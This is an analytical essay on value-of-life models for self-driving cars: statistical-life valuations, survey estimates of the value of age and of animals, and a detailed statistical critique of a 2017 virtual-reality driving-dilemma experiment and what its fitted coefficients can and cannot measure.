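# Value-of-life models: weighing harm to people, animals and objects in machine decisions

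## How numbers come to be attached to lives, animals and things

A value-of-life model assigns one number to each person, animal or object and bases choices between them on those numbers. Researchers use such models to predict whom people will spare when a collision is unavoidable, and some have proposed that self-driving cars should choose by the same numbers. Attaching numbers to lives is older than self-driving cars, as economists have put monetary values on small risks of death for decades. More recently, they have tried to do the same for dogs.

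Suppose that a self-driving car rounds a bend and cannot stop in time. It will hit a dog in its lane, a fence on one side or a pedestrian on the other. Its programmers have settled which one in advance, even if they only instructed it to stay in its lane. Most people would presumably want it to hit the fence or, if there were no fence, the dog. A ranking is enough to make these choices. But Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, raise a case in which the car will almost certainly kill a dog on one course and has a 5% chance of injuring a human on the other. Ranking people above dogs settles this case only if we add a rule that no risk to a person, however small, is acceptable to save an animal. Anyone who finds that rule too strict has to state in numbers how much more the person counts than the dog.

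Researchers usually study such cases with a forced choice, a task in which participants must pick one of two options and cannot decline or call them equal. The method descends from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Most people say they would pull the lever, but only a minority say they would push a stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path to save the same five. The number of deaths is the same in both versions, so something other than the value of the victims must affect the answers. This makes it risky to infer the value of a life from people's choices.

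Describing people's choices is also different from prescribing them. If most drivers spare a dog and hit a deer, a model that gives the dog the higher number describes those drivers correctly, even if their choice is wrong. Using the model to instruct a car requires the further premise that the car ought to do what people do. Sütfeld and colleagues accept a premise of this sort, holding that a car's ethical decisions should follow those that humans make in the same context. Government economists have long relied on a similar premise. They observe what people pay for safety and then spend public money, or impose costs on industry, at the same rate.

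### The price of a small risk

The number that these economists use is the value of a statistical life: what people pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose that someone will pay $1,000 for a measure that lowers her risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Then

value of a statistical life = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million.

If 10,000 such people each pay $1,000, together they spend $10 million and save one life on average, though nobody knows whose. Real estimates are based mostly on the labour market, where workers demand higher wages for more dangerous jobs, and on surveys that ask people what they would pay for a safety device.

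The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, in that it reflects only the rate at which the woman in the example trades money for safety when the risk is small. She would very likely refuse to die for that sum, and the rate may not hold when the risk is large or the victim is a known person. Carlson, Haeder and colleagues (2019), in *Monetizing Bowser*, describe a family that limits what it will spend to protect a grandmother from falls at home, then spends everything it has to keep her alive after she falls. A car about to hit a pedestrian seems closer to the second situation, since the danger is great and the victim is in plain view. The people who write the car's software are closer to the first, because they set a rule years ahead for a whole fleet and for victims nobody can identify yet. Whether the value of a statistical life suits a self-driving car therefore depends on whether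 one considers the decision to be made when the software is written or when the car is about to hit someone.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page with an effective date of March 2026, puts the current value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase comes from yearly adjustments for prices and real incomes, and the department has kept the method it adopted in 2013.

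In January 2026, by contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses it avoids by cutting two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. The change first appeared in a rule on power plant emissions. The agency said its earlier valuations were too uncertain. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets limits, according to ABC News (2026). W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method more than forty years ago, told Carrier Management (2026) that the new practice gives expected lives saved a value of zero.

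The EPA's assessment puts the cost to industry at roughly $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*, but includes no monetary benefit to set against it. The total is the same as if the deaths had counted for zero. Viscusi's description therefore seems fair as an account of the arithmetic, although the EPA has not declared that a life is worth nothing and may treat lives differently outside that calculation. Uncertainty is not much of a reason for leaving out a monetary estimate. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that regulatory analyses have always involved uncertainty and that a wide range of estimates is still more informative than none.

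### Lives or years of life

Public agencies mostly use one value for everyone, whatever their age. An alternative is to count the years of life saved. A road bridge that saves a child of ten preserves about seventy years, and one that saves a man of seventy preserves about fifteen. Economists have used surveys to test whether the public would accept this way of counting, asking respondents to choose between programmes that save different people.

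Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. In the questions about age, respondents chose between two medical programmes of equal cost. One would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds, and the other would save a larger number from diseases that kill 60-year-olds. The interviewers varied this larger number between households. A second question made the rejected programme more attractive, to find roughly where each respondent would switch. Other respondents chose between saving 60-year-olds and saving people of 30 or 40.

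The median respondent treated one 20-year-old as equal to seven or eight 60-year-olds (the paper gives both figures). Counting only remaining years would have given a ratio of about three. The median respondent treated one 40-year-old as equal to seven 60-year-olds, although counting years would have given about two. For one 30-year-old the figure was eleven, so value rose with age to a peak, estimated at 28, and then declined. The paper suggests that respondents may have been thinking of parents with young children. About 40% of respondents preferred to save 200 people aged 20 even when the alternative was to save 6,000 people aged 60.

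Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2003), in *Are Some Lives More Valuable?*, a working paper that they published in a journal version in 2008, came closer to the setting of a car accident. In 2001 they posted a questionnaire to 2,500 randomly chosen Swedes between 18 and 65 and were able to use 1,382 of the replies. Each respondent made seven choices between pairs of road-safety projects. A project would save between one and ten people, all from one age group, and all either pedestrians or car drivers. The authors then fitted a probit model, which turns a difference in value into a probability of choice:

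P(A chosen) = Φ(b₁Δs₁ + b₂Δs₂ + … + bₙΔsₙ).

Here Δsₖ is the number of people in group k whom project A saves, minus the number whom project B saves. The coefficient bₖ is the weight of one person in that group. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the weighted sum into the probability that a respondent chooses project A, which is one half when the two projects are equally good. The fitted weight of a ten-year-old pedestrian was 0.324 and that of a 70-year-old driver 0.068. If project A saves one such child and project B four such drivers, the sum is 0.324 − 4 × 0.068 = 0.052, and the model predicts that 52% of respondents will choose to save the child. The logistic model that Sütfeld and colleagues later fitted to driving decisions works the same way, with a slightly different curve.

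Only the ratios between the weights carry information about relative value. If all the weights were twice as large, the model would describe people with the same priorities who applied them more consistently. The authors therefore report each weight as a multiple of the lowest one, that of the 70-year-old driver:

| Age of the person saved | Pedestrian | Driver | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
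| 10 | 4.81 | (none) | 72.3 |
| 30 | 3.08 | 2.54 | 52.4 |
| 50 | 2.62 | 2.31 | 32.9 |
| 70 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 14.5 |

Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found that respondents gave more weight to people with more years left to live, but not in proportion to those years. A ten-year-old has about five times as many years ahead as a 70-year-old, but among pedestrians the child counted only 3.3 times as much. The researchers therefore reject a plain count of life-years. Their data fit a count that gives distant years less weight than near ones, with a discount of between 1.7% and 3.6% a year depending on the age group. Sütfeld and colleagues summarize the result more loosely, saying that saved life-years, not the number of saved lives, were the most important factor.

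The table also shows that drivers counted for less than pedestrians of the same age. Years of life cannot explain this, because both have as long to live. The gap was 17% at age 30, 12% at 50 and 31% at 70. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson take this to show that responsibility or vulnerability matters to people in addition to welfare. Sütfeld and colleagues read it as a matter of consent, since the driver has chosen to take part in motor traffic. The survey results don't establish which reading is right. Either way, a single number for "a person of 30" averages over the difference between drivers and pedestrians, which respondents cared about.

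American and Swedish respondents both valued the young more, but by different amounts. The Americans valued a young adult more than her remaining years would warrant, while the Swedes valued a child less than the child's remaining years would. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson report that a 1997 survey by Johannesson and Johansson found that people treated one 30-year-old as equal to 41 people of 70, whereas the table above puts the same exchange rate, for pedestrians, at about two. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suspect that the difference comes from the method. A respondent who gets only one question may use it to say that the young should come first, and so choose them at almost any ratio, while a respondent who gets seven can show the limits of that priority. The earlier surveys also concerned diseases, and people may see death at 70 as natural in a way that death under a car is not.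 Both explanations are plausible, but none of these studies compared the two survey forms on the same people. Until someone does, a twentyfold difference between two published exchange rates is a good reason not to build either of them into a machine. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson themselves write that they do not propose that policy should necessarily apply their result.

### What a dog is worth, and to whom

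The value of a dog's life can be estimated from what its owner would pay to reduce its risk of dying. Carlson and colleagues surveyed 4,682 American dog owners and described to them a new strain of canine influenza that would give a dog in their area a 12% chance of dying from it over the coming year. A vaccine would lower the risk to 2%. Each owner saw one price, drawn at random between $5 and $3,000, and accepted or refused it. Since people accept hypothetical prices more easily than real ones, the researchers counted an acceptance only if the owner rated their certainty at least 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. On this basis, the average owner would pay about $676. Dividing this by the 0.10 reduction in risk gives a value of roughly $6,760 for a statistical dog.

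This figure is uncertain. Another group of owners was asked about a weaker vaccine, which lowered the risk from 12% to 6%. If owners paid in proportion to the protection, they should have offered about $406. They offered $603, which implies a value of $10,050 per dog. The study counts the lower offer in its favour. But $603 is well within the margin of error around $676, so many owners may have taken little notice of how well the vaccine worked. Dropping the filter for certainty also nearly doubles the estimates. The study settles on $10,000, which it calls a very round number and a first estimate. That is far more than an American court would usually award, since courts mostly limit damages for a dog to its market value.

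All of these sums measure the owner's loss, and the paper acknowledges that the willingness to pay is the keepers', not the dogs'. The method gives a stray almost no value because nobody would pay for its vaccine, although a stray killed by a car presumably loses as much as a pet does. *Animals in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an article on American administrative law, objects to leaving out the animals' own welfare. It claims that agencies typically may count animal welfare when they weigh costs and benefits, and, more strongly, that they often must do so if a policy affects animals substantially. For the stronger claim, it argues that cost-benefit analysis exists to improve welfare and that nobody has given a good reason to leave animal welfare out entirely.

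Counting an animal's welfare requires a way to compare it with a person's. Roughly, one would score how well the animal lives on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the score by the length of its life. One would then adjust the result for how much welfare its species is capable of, relative to humans, and convert it into money at the rate for a healthy year of human life. The result depends most on the adjustment for species, which Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares ways of doing good, has tried to estimate. Its researchers reviewed 90 traits in 11 species and estimated a welfare range for each, meaning the distance between the best and worst experiences the animal can have, as a share of that distance in humans. According to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*, the estimates were about 52% for pigs and 33% for chickens.

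A chicken's welfare range of 33% does not mean that three chickens' lives are worth as much as one person's, because a chicken lives for a much shorter time and may never come near the top of its range. The estimates are also very uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* calls them placeholders, though the best available, and offers them for decisions that cannot wait for better research. *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* adds that the researchers had to use their own judgement about which traits to include, how to weight them and how likely each species is to be sentient, in a field so young that other experts might have chosen quite differently. This criticism seems right, but it concerns the precision of the numbers and does not make the owner's willingness to pay a better measure of what happens to the animal.

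### Fences, and the trouble with one table

Objects are easier to value than people or animals. A fence is worth what it costs to repair or replace, and once someone pays that amount, the owner is roughly back where she started. Agencies already count such damage alongside deaths and injuries. For example, FMCSA, the American regulator of trucks and buses, has a method for calculating the cost of fatal, injury and non-injury crashes. The repair bill doesn't include any danger to the people in a car that hits the fence, so one has to count that separately, as harm to persons.

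A car can't weigh all these results on one scale, because they measure different things. The dog's value is based on what an owner would pay, while the pig's welfare range is based on what the animal can feel. In 2018, the year of the dog survey, the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $10.5 million. At $10,000 a dog, one person equals 1,050 dogs, so the car should kill a dog rather than run a risk of more than about 1 in 1,000 of killing a person. Pigs have no comparable survey of owners, so the only number available is their welfare range, 52% of a human's. Using that number, the car should accept a risk of up to 52% of killing a pedestrian to spare a pig. Together, the two calculations imply that a pig is worth more than five hundred dogs, which almost nobody believes.

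The figures for humans are not much easier to combine. The value of a statistical life comes from what people spend of their own money on their own safety, while the Swedish respondents were acting as planners who divided safety among strangers. Their answers give ratios, not dollar amounts. One could convert the ratios to dollars by setting the value of a 30-year-old pedestrian at $14.2 million, but neither source supports that step, and a philosopher who holds that persons have no price will reject any such figure. These problems matter little in the original case, because every method that covers them ranks the fence below the dog and the dog below the pedestrian. But the car needed numbers for the cases where the ranking is not enough, and there the answer depends on how far apart the values are, which changes with the method. Sütfeld and colleagues instead put people, animals and objects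 into the same forced choice and estimated all the values from what drivers did.

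## One value for each obstacle: the 2017 virtual driving experiment

Sütfeld and colleagues used a headset to place each driver in a virtual car on a two-lane suburban road, with fog hiding the road ahead. Two obstacles then came into view, one in each lane, and the driver used the arrow keys to choose a lane and therefore which obstacle to hit. The car could not brake or stop between the lanes. The controls stopped working about 15 metres before the collision, and just before impact the picture froze and the screen faded to black.

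The researchers used virtual reality instead of asking the same questions on paper because they suspected that people do not always act as they say they would. They cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which about 10% of participants endorsed pushing the stranger off the footbridge when they read about the case, while up to 70% pushed him in virtual reality.

The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups. An empty lane was an eighteenth option, making 153 possible pairs. Each participant made nine drives with four seconds to choose and nine with one second, and met each obstacle about once in each set of nine. The researchers set the time limit by changing the car's speed and the fog's distance, and a rising tone signalled how much time was left. Participants knew that nobody could watch their choices, because the outside screens were off.

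The experiment tested 105 people aged 18 to 60, 76 of them men. Most were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference. The researchers excluded one person who had partly misunderstood the task and three whose choices went against the model's predictions in more than half of their trials. That left 101 people and 909 trials in each time condition, or about six trials for each pair of obstacles.

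Removing people because they disagree with a model makes the model look better, though the effect here is small. The three outliers made 27 drives in the slow condition, and if the best model had been wrong about all 27, its accuracy would have been about 89% instead of 92%. The outliers may have misread the task, but they may instead have cared more about animals than most people do, in which case the fitted values leave out a real moral view.

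### Three models of the same choices

The researchers pooled the trials of all participants and fitted three logistic models to them. In each model the probability that the driver ends up in the left lane is

P(left) = 1/(1 + e^(−X)).

When X is zero, the two lanes are equally likely, and as X grows, the left lane becomes more likely. The models differ only in how they calculate X.

The pairing model gives every pair of obstacles its own number:

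X = c·d + s·a + b.

Here d is the coefficient for a pair of obstacles, for example boy and woman. The sign c is 1 or −1, depending on which of the two is in the left lane. The sign s is 1 if the car starts in the left lane and −1 if it starts in the right one, and a measures how much the starting lane matters. The constant b is a general preference for the left lane. With one coefficient for each of the 153 pairs, plus a and b, the model has 155 parameters. The researchers included it as a benchmark. It isn't a value-of-life model, because it assigns a coefficient to each pair of obstacles instead of a value to each obstacle.

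The obstacle model gives each obstacle one number, v, whatever it is up against:

X = v(right) − v(left) + s·a + b.

A driver who goes left spares whatever is on the right, so a higher value on the right makes the left lane more likely. There are 18 values, one of them for the empty lane, and 20 parameters in all. The researchers interpret the 18 coefficients as values of life. In the slow condition the boy's was 2.76 and the man's 2.12. If the boy is on the right and the man on the left, then, leaving the lane terms aside,

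X = 2.76 − 2.12 = 0.64, and P(left) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.64)) = 0.655.

The model therefore predicts that drivers will spare the boy in 65.5% of such cases. The model uses only the difference between the two values, not their ratio, so the values don't imply that a boy counts 1.3 times as much as a man.

The cluster model has the same form but gives one number to each category of obstacle:

X = k(right) − k(left) + s·a + b.

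The categories came from a clustering procedure, which started with every obstacle on its own and merged those that drivers had spared about equally often. The researchers then fitted a model for each possible number of clusters and kept the best. In the slow condition, the best model had five clusters: the empty lane, objects, animals, people, and groups of people and animals. Adding a and b gives seven parameters. All animals have the same value in this model, so it can only use the lane terms to predict a choice between two of them.

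### What the models got right

To compare the models, the researchers measured their accuracy by cross-validation, which means fitting a model to nine tenths of the trials, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. They also calculated the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a model fits the trials and adds a penalty for each parameter, so a lower score is better.

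| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, 4 seconds | BIC, 4 seconds | Accuracy, 1 second | BIC, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.33% | 1,349 | 78.77% | 1,564 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.64% | 557 | 80.75% | 771 |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.20% | 497 | 80.53% | 691 |
| Cluster, no lane terms | 5 | 86.36% | 500 | 82.29% | 679 |

The obstacle model had about an eighth as many parameters as the pairing model and predicted new choices slightly better. Sütfeld and colleagues had hypothesized that a single scale of value fully captures choices between two obstacles, and they regard the hypothesis as confirmed.

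The comparison shows only that one value per obstacle predicts choices better from a data set of this size. With 909 trials, the BIC penalty is about 6.8 per parameter, so the pairing model's score of 1,349 consists of roughly 1,056 points of penalty and only 293 of misfit, against 421 points of misfit for the obstacle model. The pairing model therefore fitted the collected trials more closely, as one would expect with so many parameters, but it lost that advantage on trials it had not seen. It had only about six trials from which to estimate each pair. If drivers would spare one obstacle over another 70% of the time, six trials will quite often split three to three or go six to nil. With so little data, the pairing model would probably have lost even if some pairs did not fit a single scale. The researchers concede that they cannot rule out more complex effects at a finer level.

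They found one apparent violation of the scale, but it is weak evidence against the obstacle model. In the slow condition, the pairing model put the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. No set of single values can reproduce this cycle. However, if drivers cared equally about all three animals and chance decided the order in each pair, a cycle would appear about one time in four.

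### Easy pairs and close ones

An accuracy of 91% is less impressive because many of the choices were easy to predict. In the slides *Ethische Fragen künstlicher intelligenter Systeme am Beispiel von autonomen Fahrzeugen*, König, one of the experiment's authors, reports that drivers nearly always spared a human over an animal, and calls the differences between people, animals and objects nearly categorical. Ranking people above animals and animals above objects is enough to predict such choices.

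However the 17 obstacles are divided among the four categories, at least 28 of the 153 pairs must consist of two obstacles from the same category. If we used only a ranking of the categories, predicted every choice between categories correctly and guessed the rest at random, we would be right at most 91% of the time. That is almost exactly the accuracy of the obstacle model with its 18 separate values. Real drivers make mistakes, so no model could predict every choice between categories, and the fitted models must have done somewhat better than chance on pairs from the same category.

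Some of that success came from accounting for the lane the car started in. In the slow condition, adding the starting lane to the bare cluster model raised its accuracy from 86.36% to 91.20%. Part of this gain may be an artifact of how the software broke exact ties, because adding only the negligible general preference for the left lane raised accuracy to 89.22%.

We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether drivers weigh people and animals on one scale or simply put people first. König notes that the presence of an animal did influence choices between people that were otherwise balanced. We would expect this if values add up, but also under strict priority, a rule that considers a lower-ranked kind of harm only when the options tie on every higher-ranked kind. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases that pit a small risk to a person against a large harm to an animal,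 like the dog and the 5% chance of injuring a human. In this experiment the car always hit whatever stood in the chosen lane. Sütfeld and colleagues leave differing probabilities and severities for later work, so their data do not cover the case they used to motivate numerical values.

The evidence on differences within a category is also thin. The researchers expected individual values to predict better than category values, because they thought distinctions such as that between children and adults would matter. They rejected this hypothesis when the cluster model matched the obstacle model's accuracy and had the lower BIC. In the obstacle model, children did have higher values than adults, and the dog consistently had a higher value than the other animals. Both orderings agree with common sense, but they are only suggestive.

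The BIC scores give a rough check on these hints. Going from five category values to 18 obstacle values adds 13 parameters, which we would expect to reduce the misfit by about 13 points if they captured only noise. They reduced it by 29 points in the slow condition and 9 in the fast condition. So when drivers had four seconds, they probably did value obstacles within the same category differently, but the improvement in fit was too small to outweigh the BIC's penalty for the extra parameters.

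Later experiments with more trials that made participants choose between people found clear differences in whom they saved. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, ran two studies with 85 and 93 participants, the second without animals. Across both studies, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, women and girls in about 60%, and elderly people in about 10%. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, also found that 189 virtual drivers took the victims' age into account.

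*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, lists a preference for "young over old" among the 2017 experiment's main findings. The experiment gave the boy a higher coefficient than the man, but the researchers concluded that such distinctions had not improved their predictions. The later studies are better evidence that drivers favour the young.

### The man and the woman

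The obstacle model's most problematic prediction is for choices between a man and a woman. In the slow condition, the man's coefficient was 2.12 and the woman's was 1.79. This difference of 0.33 implies that drivers would sacrifice the man in 41.8% of direct comparisons, but they sacrificed him in four out of five.

With only five trials, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in ten even if the model were correct. But other evidence also suggests that the model had the order wrong. An earlier virtual trolley experiment by Skulmowski and colleagues found that participants sacrificed the man in about 58% of such choices, and the 2019 studies found a considerable bias in favour of females.

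The mistake, if it is one, comes from how the model estimates its values. Each obstacle appeared in roughly 100 slow trials but was paired with any one other obstacle in only about six of them. The man's value therefore depends mostly on trials against animals, objects, groups and the empty lane. Nearly everyone spares a person over a goat, so a few unusual choices or wrong key presses in those trials can lift the man above the woman, even if drivers tend to save her when the two appear together. The model assumes that values carry over from one comparison to another, which seems harmless for people against animals because the gap is so wide, but can give the wrong answer for one adult against another.

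Sütfeld and colleagues suggest a different explanation. Skulmowski and colleagues had found that people who tended to give socially desirable answers were more likely to sacrifice men. If people spare the woman partly because others would approve, doing so may take some thought, and the preference may therefore disappear when time is short. With one second to choose, drivers saved the man in four of seven cases. Sütfeld and colleagues rightly call this analysis exploratory, since it compares five trials with seven.

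### One second to decide

Time pressure made the choices harder to predict. Accuracy fell by ten to eleven percentage points for the pairing, obstacle and full cluster models, and by about four for the cluster model without lane terms. The range of the obstacle model's coefficients halved. The best clustering now had four groups, which no longer matched the natural categories. A statistical test showed that separate coefficients for the two conditions fitted better than a shared set (p = 0.037). The researchers had predicted less consistent choices under time pressure and consider that prediction confirmed.

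The researchers used trials in which one lane was empty to estimate how often drivers pressed the wrong key. They counted hitting the only obstacle as an error because it is hard to explain as a moral choice. Drivers did this in 2.8% of such trials when they had four seconds to respond and in 12.0% when they had one second. Each participant saw an empty lane about once in each condition, so the rates amount to around three and twelve errors, respectively.

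These slips could account for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. If drivers made them at the same rates in every trial, a model that scored 91% in the slow condition should score about 83% in the fast one, where the best cluster model scored 82.29%. The researchers say they cannot tell whether people's moral decisions became less clear under pressure or whether they only made more errors. How far such errors pull the fitted values together matters for interpreting the coefficients.

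Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that algorithmic decisions can be largely preferable to human ones when time is very short. This seems right for steering, whichever explanation is correct, since a computer won't fumble for a key and hit a pedestrian. But it only supports letting a machine carry out the decision, and doesn't establish which values the machine should have.

Drivers with four seconds also showed an omission bias, a tendency to leave things as they are even when that causes equal or greater harm. The fitted starting-lane coefficient was −0.47, which the authors read as a reluctance to switch lanes. With the starting lane coded as printed, a negative coefficient would mean the opposite, so the paper presumably contains a sign error. On the authors' reading, a driver who faces two equally valued obstacles stays in lane about 62% of the time. They describe the effect as small compared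 with the gaps between categories, so it would not lead a driver to hit a person instead of an object.

The omission bias disappeared when drivers had one second to choose. They changed lanes 1.04 times per trial, compared with 0.82 when they had more time, even though a driver who runs out of time stays in the same lane. Their errors came as much from moving into the wrong lane as from failing to leave it.

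The result also fits badly with dual-process theories of moral judgement. According to the best-known of these, by the psychologist Joshua Greene, quick emotional reactions favour rules against doing harm, and slower reasoning favours whatever does the least harm overall. More time should then weaken the bias towards staying in lane. The researchers point out that experiments in this tradition usually give people at least eight seconds, and often minutes, so one second may be too short for the theory to apply. There may also be less to explain than they suppose, because if the bias had shrunk by half along with the other coefficients, the noisier fast trials could easily have hidden the change.

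### What the authors leave open

Sütfeld and colleagues call value-of-life models "a viable solution for real world applications in self-driving cars", but they also write that their study is a starting point and does not provide a fleshed-out model for such use. *Response* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2018), a reply to a critic, describes the work more modestly as an examination of feasibility. That description fits the data better. For example, Sütfeld and colleagues propose that engineers could test a few obstacles and interpolate the rest, such as people of intermediate ages. Interpolating between ages requires reliable differences between people of different ages, but individual values brought no clear improvement there.

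Among the experiment's limits, the researchers note that each obstacle had only one 3D model, so every driver who met a dog met the same dog. The dog's coefficient may partly reflect how that animal looked, and the same holds for the boy, the man and the woman. Interpreting single coefficients would require several models of each obstacle.

The setting was also artificial. Participants had four seconds to react but could not brake, as a real driver would. They steered with a keyboard and could only change lanes completely. The researchers accepted these limits because they wanted participants to have enough time to decide and no way to avoid deciding, but they acknowledge that the scene may have been less convincing as a result. They also left out dilemmas in which the driver could sacrifice himself, or in which one person is on the sidewalk and another has carelessly stepped into the road.

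Nearly three quarters of the participants were men, and most of the sample came from a university or a philosophy conference. The analysis ignored differences between participants, so the coefficients describe the group but may not describe any individual in it. According to the paper, models representative of a society's moral judgement would need larger and explicitly balanced samples.

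## What a fitted value does and does not measure

A larger and better balanced sample would make the boy's coefficient of 2.76 more precise, but it would not settle what the coefficient measures. Someone who reads it as the value of his life might say that he is worth more than the man, whose coefficient is 2.12. They might also say that he is worth 0.64 more, or 1.3 times as much. Each claim assumes more than the one before, and the type of scale determines which of them make sense.

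The usual classification of scales comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. An ordinal scale gives only an order. For example, the Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same increase in hardness as the step from 8 to 9. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero is arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, something at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as something at 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, which is not a doubling. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, has a real zero, so a sack that is twice as heavy as another in kilograms is also twice as heavy in pounds.

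We need a ratio scale to say that one life is worth ten of another, and the choices in the 2017 driving experiment don't provide one.

### The missing zero

Since a logistic model uses only the differences between values, adding 10 to all 18 coefficients changes none of its predictions. The boy then has 12.76 and the man 12.12, still 0.64 apart, but the ratio of boy to man falls from 1.30 to 1.05. Subtracting 2 instead raises the ratio to 6.3. All these sets of numbers fit the choices equally well, so more data of the same kind would not help us choose between them. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a SAS software manual, explains that this holds for choice models generally, because adding a constant to the value of every option never changes which one a person chooses.

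The boy's coefficient came out as 2.76 and not 12.76 because the software Sütfeld and colleagues used applies a small penalty to large coefficients. The standard penalty depends on the sum of the squared coefficients. For given differences between the coefficients, that sum is smallest when they average zero. If the researchers used this form, 2.76 is the boy's distance above the average of the 18 options. Had they included more fences and fewer people, the average would have been lower and the ratio of boy to man closer to one, even if no driver's feelings about either had changed.

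The empty lane looks like a natural zero because a driver who takes it harms nobody. Health economists have used death in a similar way. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* discusses a survey in which respondents in effect chose between death and various states of life, so that a model could set death at zero and measure the other states relative to it.

The fitted distance between an obstacle and the empty lane depends on how often drivers hit the obstacle when they could have hit nothing. Sütfeld and colleagues treat these cases as wrong key presses. If drivers press the wrong key 2.8% of the time whatever the obstacle is, the log-odds of avoiding it are ln(0.972/0.028) = 3.55 for both a fence and a boy. The fitted model does separate the fence from the boy, because it also uses trials in which they were paired with other obstacles. But each obstacle's distance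 from the empty lane still depends on the rate of wrong key presses, so fewer errors would have raised every obstacle's fitted value.

### Value mixed with noise

Differences between coefficients have a related problem, which is that their unit depends on how consistently people choose. We can show this by adding a number α to the model, for how closely drivers' choices follow their values. Leaving the lane terms aside,

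P(left) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(v(right) − v(left)))).

A difference in value of 0.64 with α = 1 gives a probability of 65.5%, as does a difference of 0.32 with α = 2 or 1.28 with α = 0.5. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, explain that an analyst can estimate only the product of α and the values. Analysts usually fix α at 1 by convention. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2019), in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, used data from two choice experiments to show that published estimates can change with such arbitrary conventions.

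The range of the coefficients halved when drivers had one second to decide instead of four. Sütfeld and colleagues do not settle why, but the error rates in trials with an empty lane allow a rough check, which is not in their paper. Drivers erred in 2.8% of these trials with four seconds and 12.0% with one, so the log-odds of a correct choice fell from 3.55 to 1.99. The ratio is 0.56, close to the reported 0.50 for the coefficients. More mistakes could therefore explain nearly all of the shrinkage, with no change in what drivers valued.

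That agreement is weak evidence at best. The two rates are based on so few errors that the ratio could be anywhere between roughly 0.3 and 0.8. The same trials helped determine the coefficients, so some agreement was to be expected.

In the fast condition, the empty lane and the groups, at the two ends of the scale, were no longer well separated from their neighbours. This does favour mistakes as the explanation, because random slips shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. If drivers press the wrong key 12% of the time, a preference of 65.5% becomes 61.8% and its log-odds fall by a quarter, while a preference of 99% becomes 87.2% and its log-odds fall by more than half.

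The researchers found that separate coefficients for the two conditions fitted better than a shared set, but extra noise alone would produce that result, so the test could not show whether time pressure changed people's values. They did not test a model with one set of values and a single extra number that shrinks all of them under time pressure. Such a model is feasible because analysts can estimate how noisy one set of choices is relative to another, as *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized* notes. Hess and Rose object to separating noise from values when both vary randomly between people, but they exempt models that tie the noise to something measurable about the choice, such as a time limit. *Guidance or Misdirection?*, a study of health preferences, takes this approach to test whether feedback changes what respondents want or only how consistently they choose.

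The consistency of a person's choices is still some evidence of how strong their preference is. According to *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, people in a wide variety of tasks choose more consistently when they prefer one option more strongly. So for a single person doing a single task, a larger difference between coefficients probably indicates a stronger preference.

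The coefficients of the driving experiment, however, come from the pooled choices of 101 people. Every driver may spare the boy 65.5% of the time, or 65.5% of drivers may always spare the boy while the rest always spare the man. The model gives the same 0.64 in both cases, but in the second it measures how many people prefer to spare the boy, not how strongly they prefer it. Similarly, nearly everyone would take $101 over $100, so a logistic model would fit a huge gap between the values of the two amounts, though they differ by only a dollar.

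### When nearly everyone agrees

Choices between people and animals are much like the choice between $101 and $100, in that almost everyone chooses the same way. Suppose that 100 drivers each choose between a person and a goat, and all of them spare the person. If a model's values for the person and the goat differ by 5, the probability of this result is 51%. With a gap of 10 the probability is 99.5%, and with a gap of 20 it is higher still. A larger gap always fits a little better, so no gap fits best.

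The software still reports a finite number because it penalizes large coefficients. If it subtracts λg²/2 from the logarithm of the probability, where g is the gap and λ is the strength of the penalty, the same 100 choices give a gap of 3.4 when λ is 1, 7.2 when λ is 0.01, and 22.2 when λ is 10⁻⁹, the strength that Sütfeld and colleagues report. These differences come from the choice of λ and reflect nothing about the drivers.

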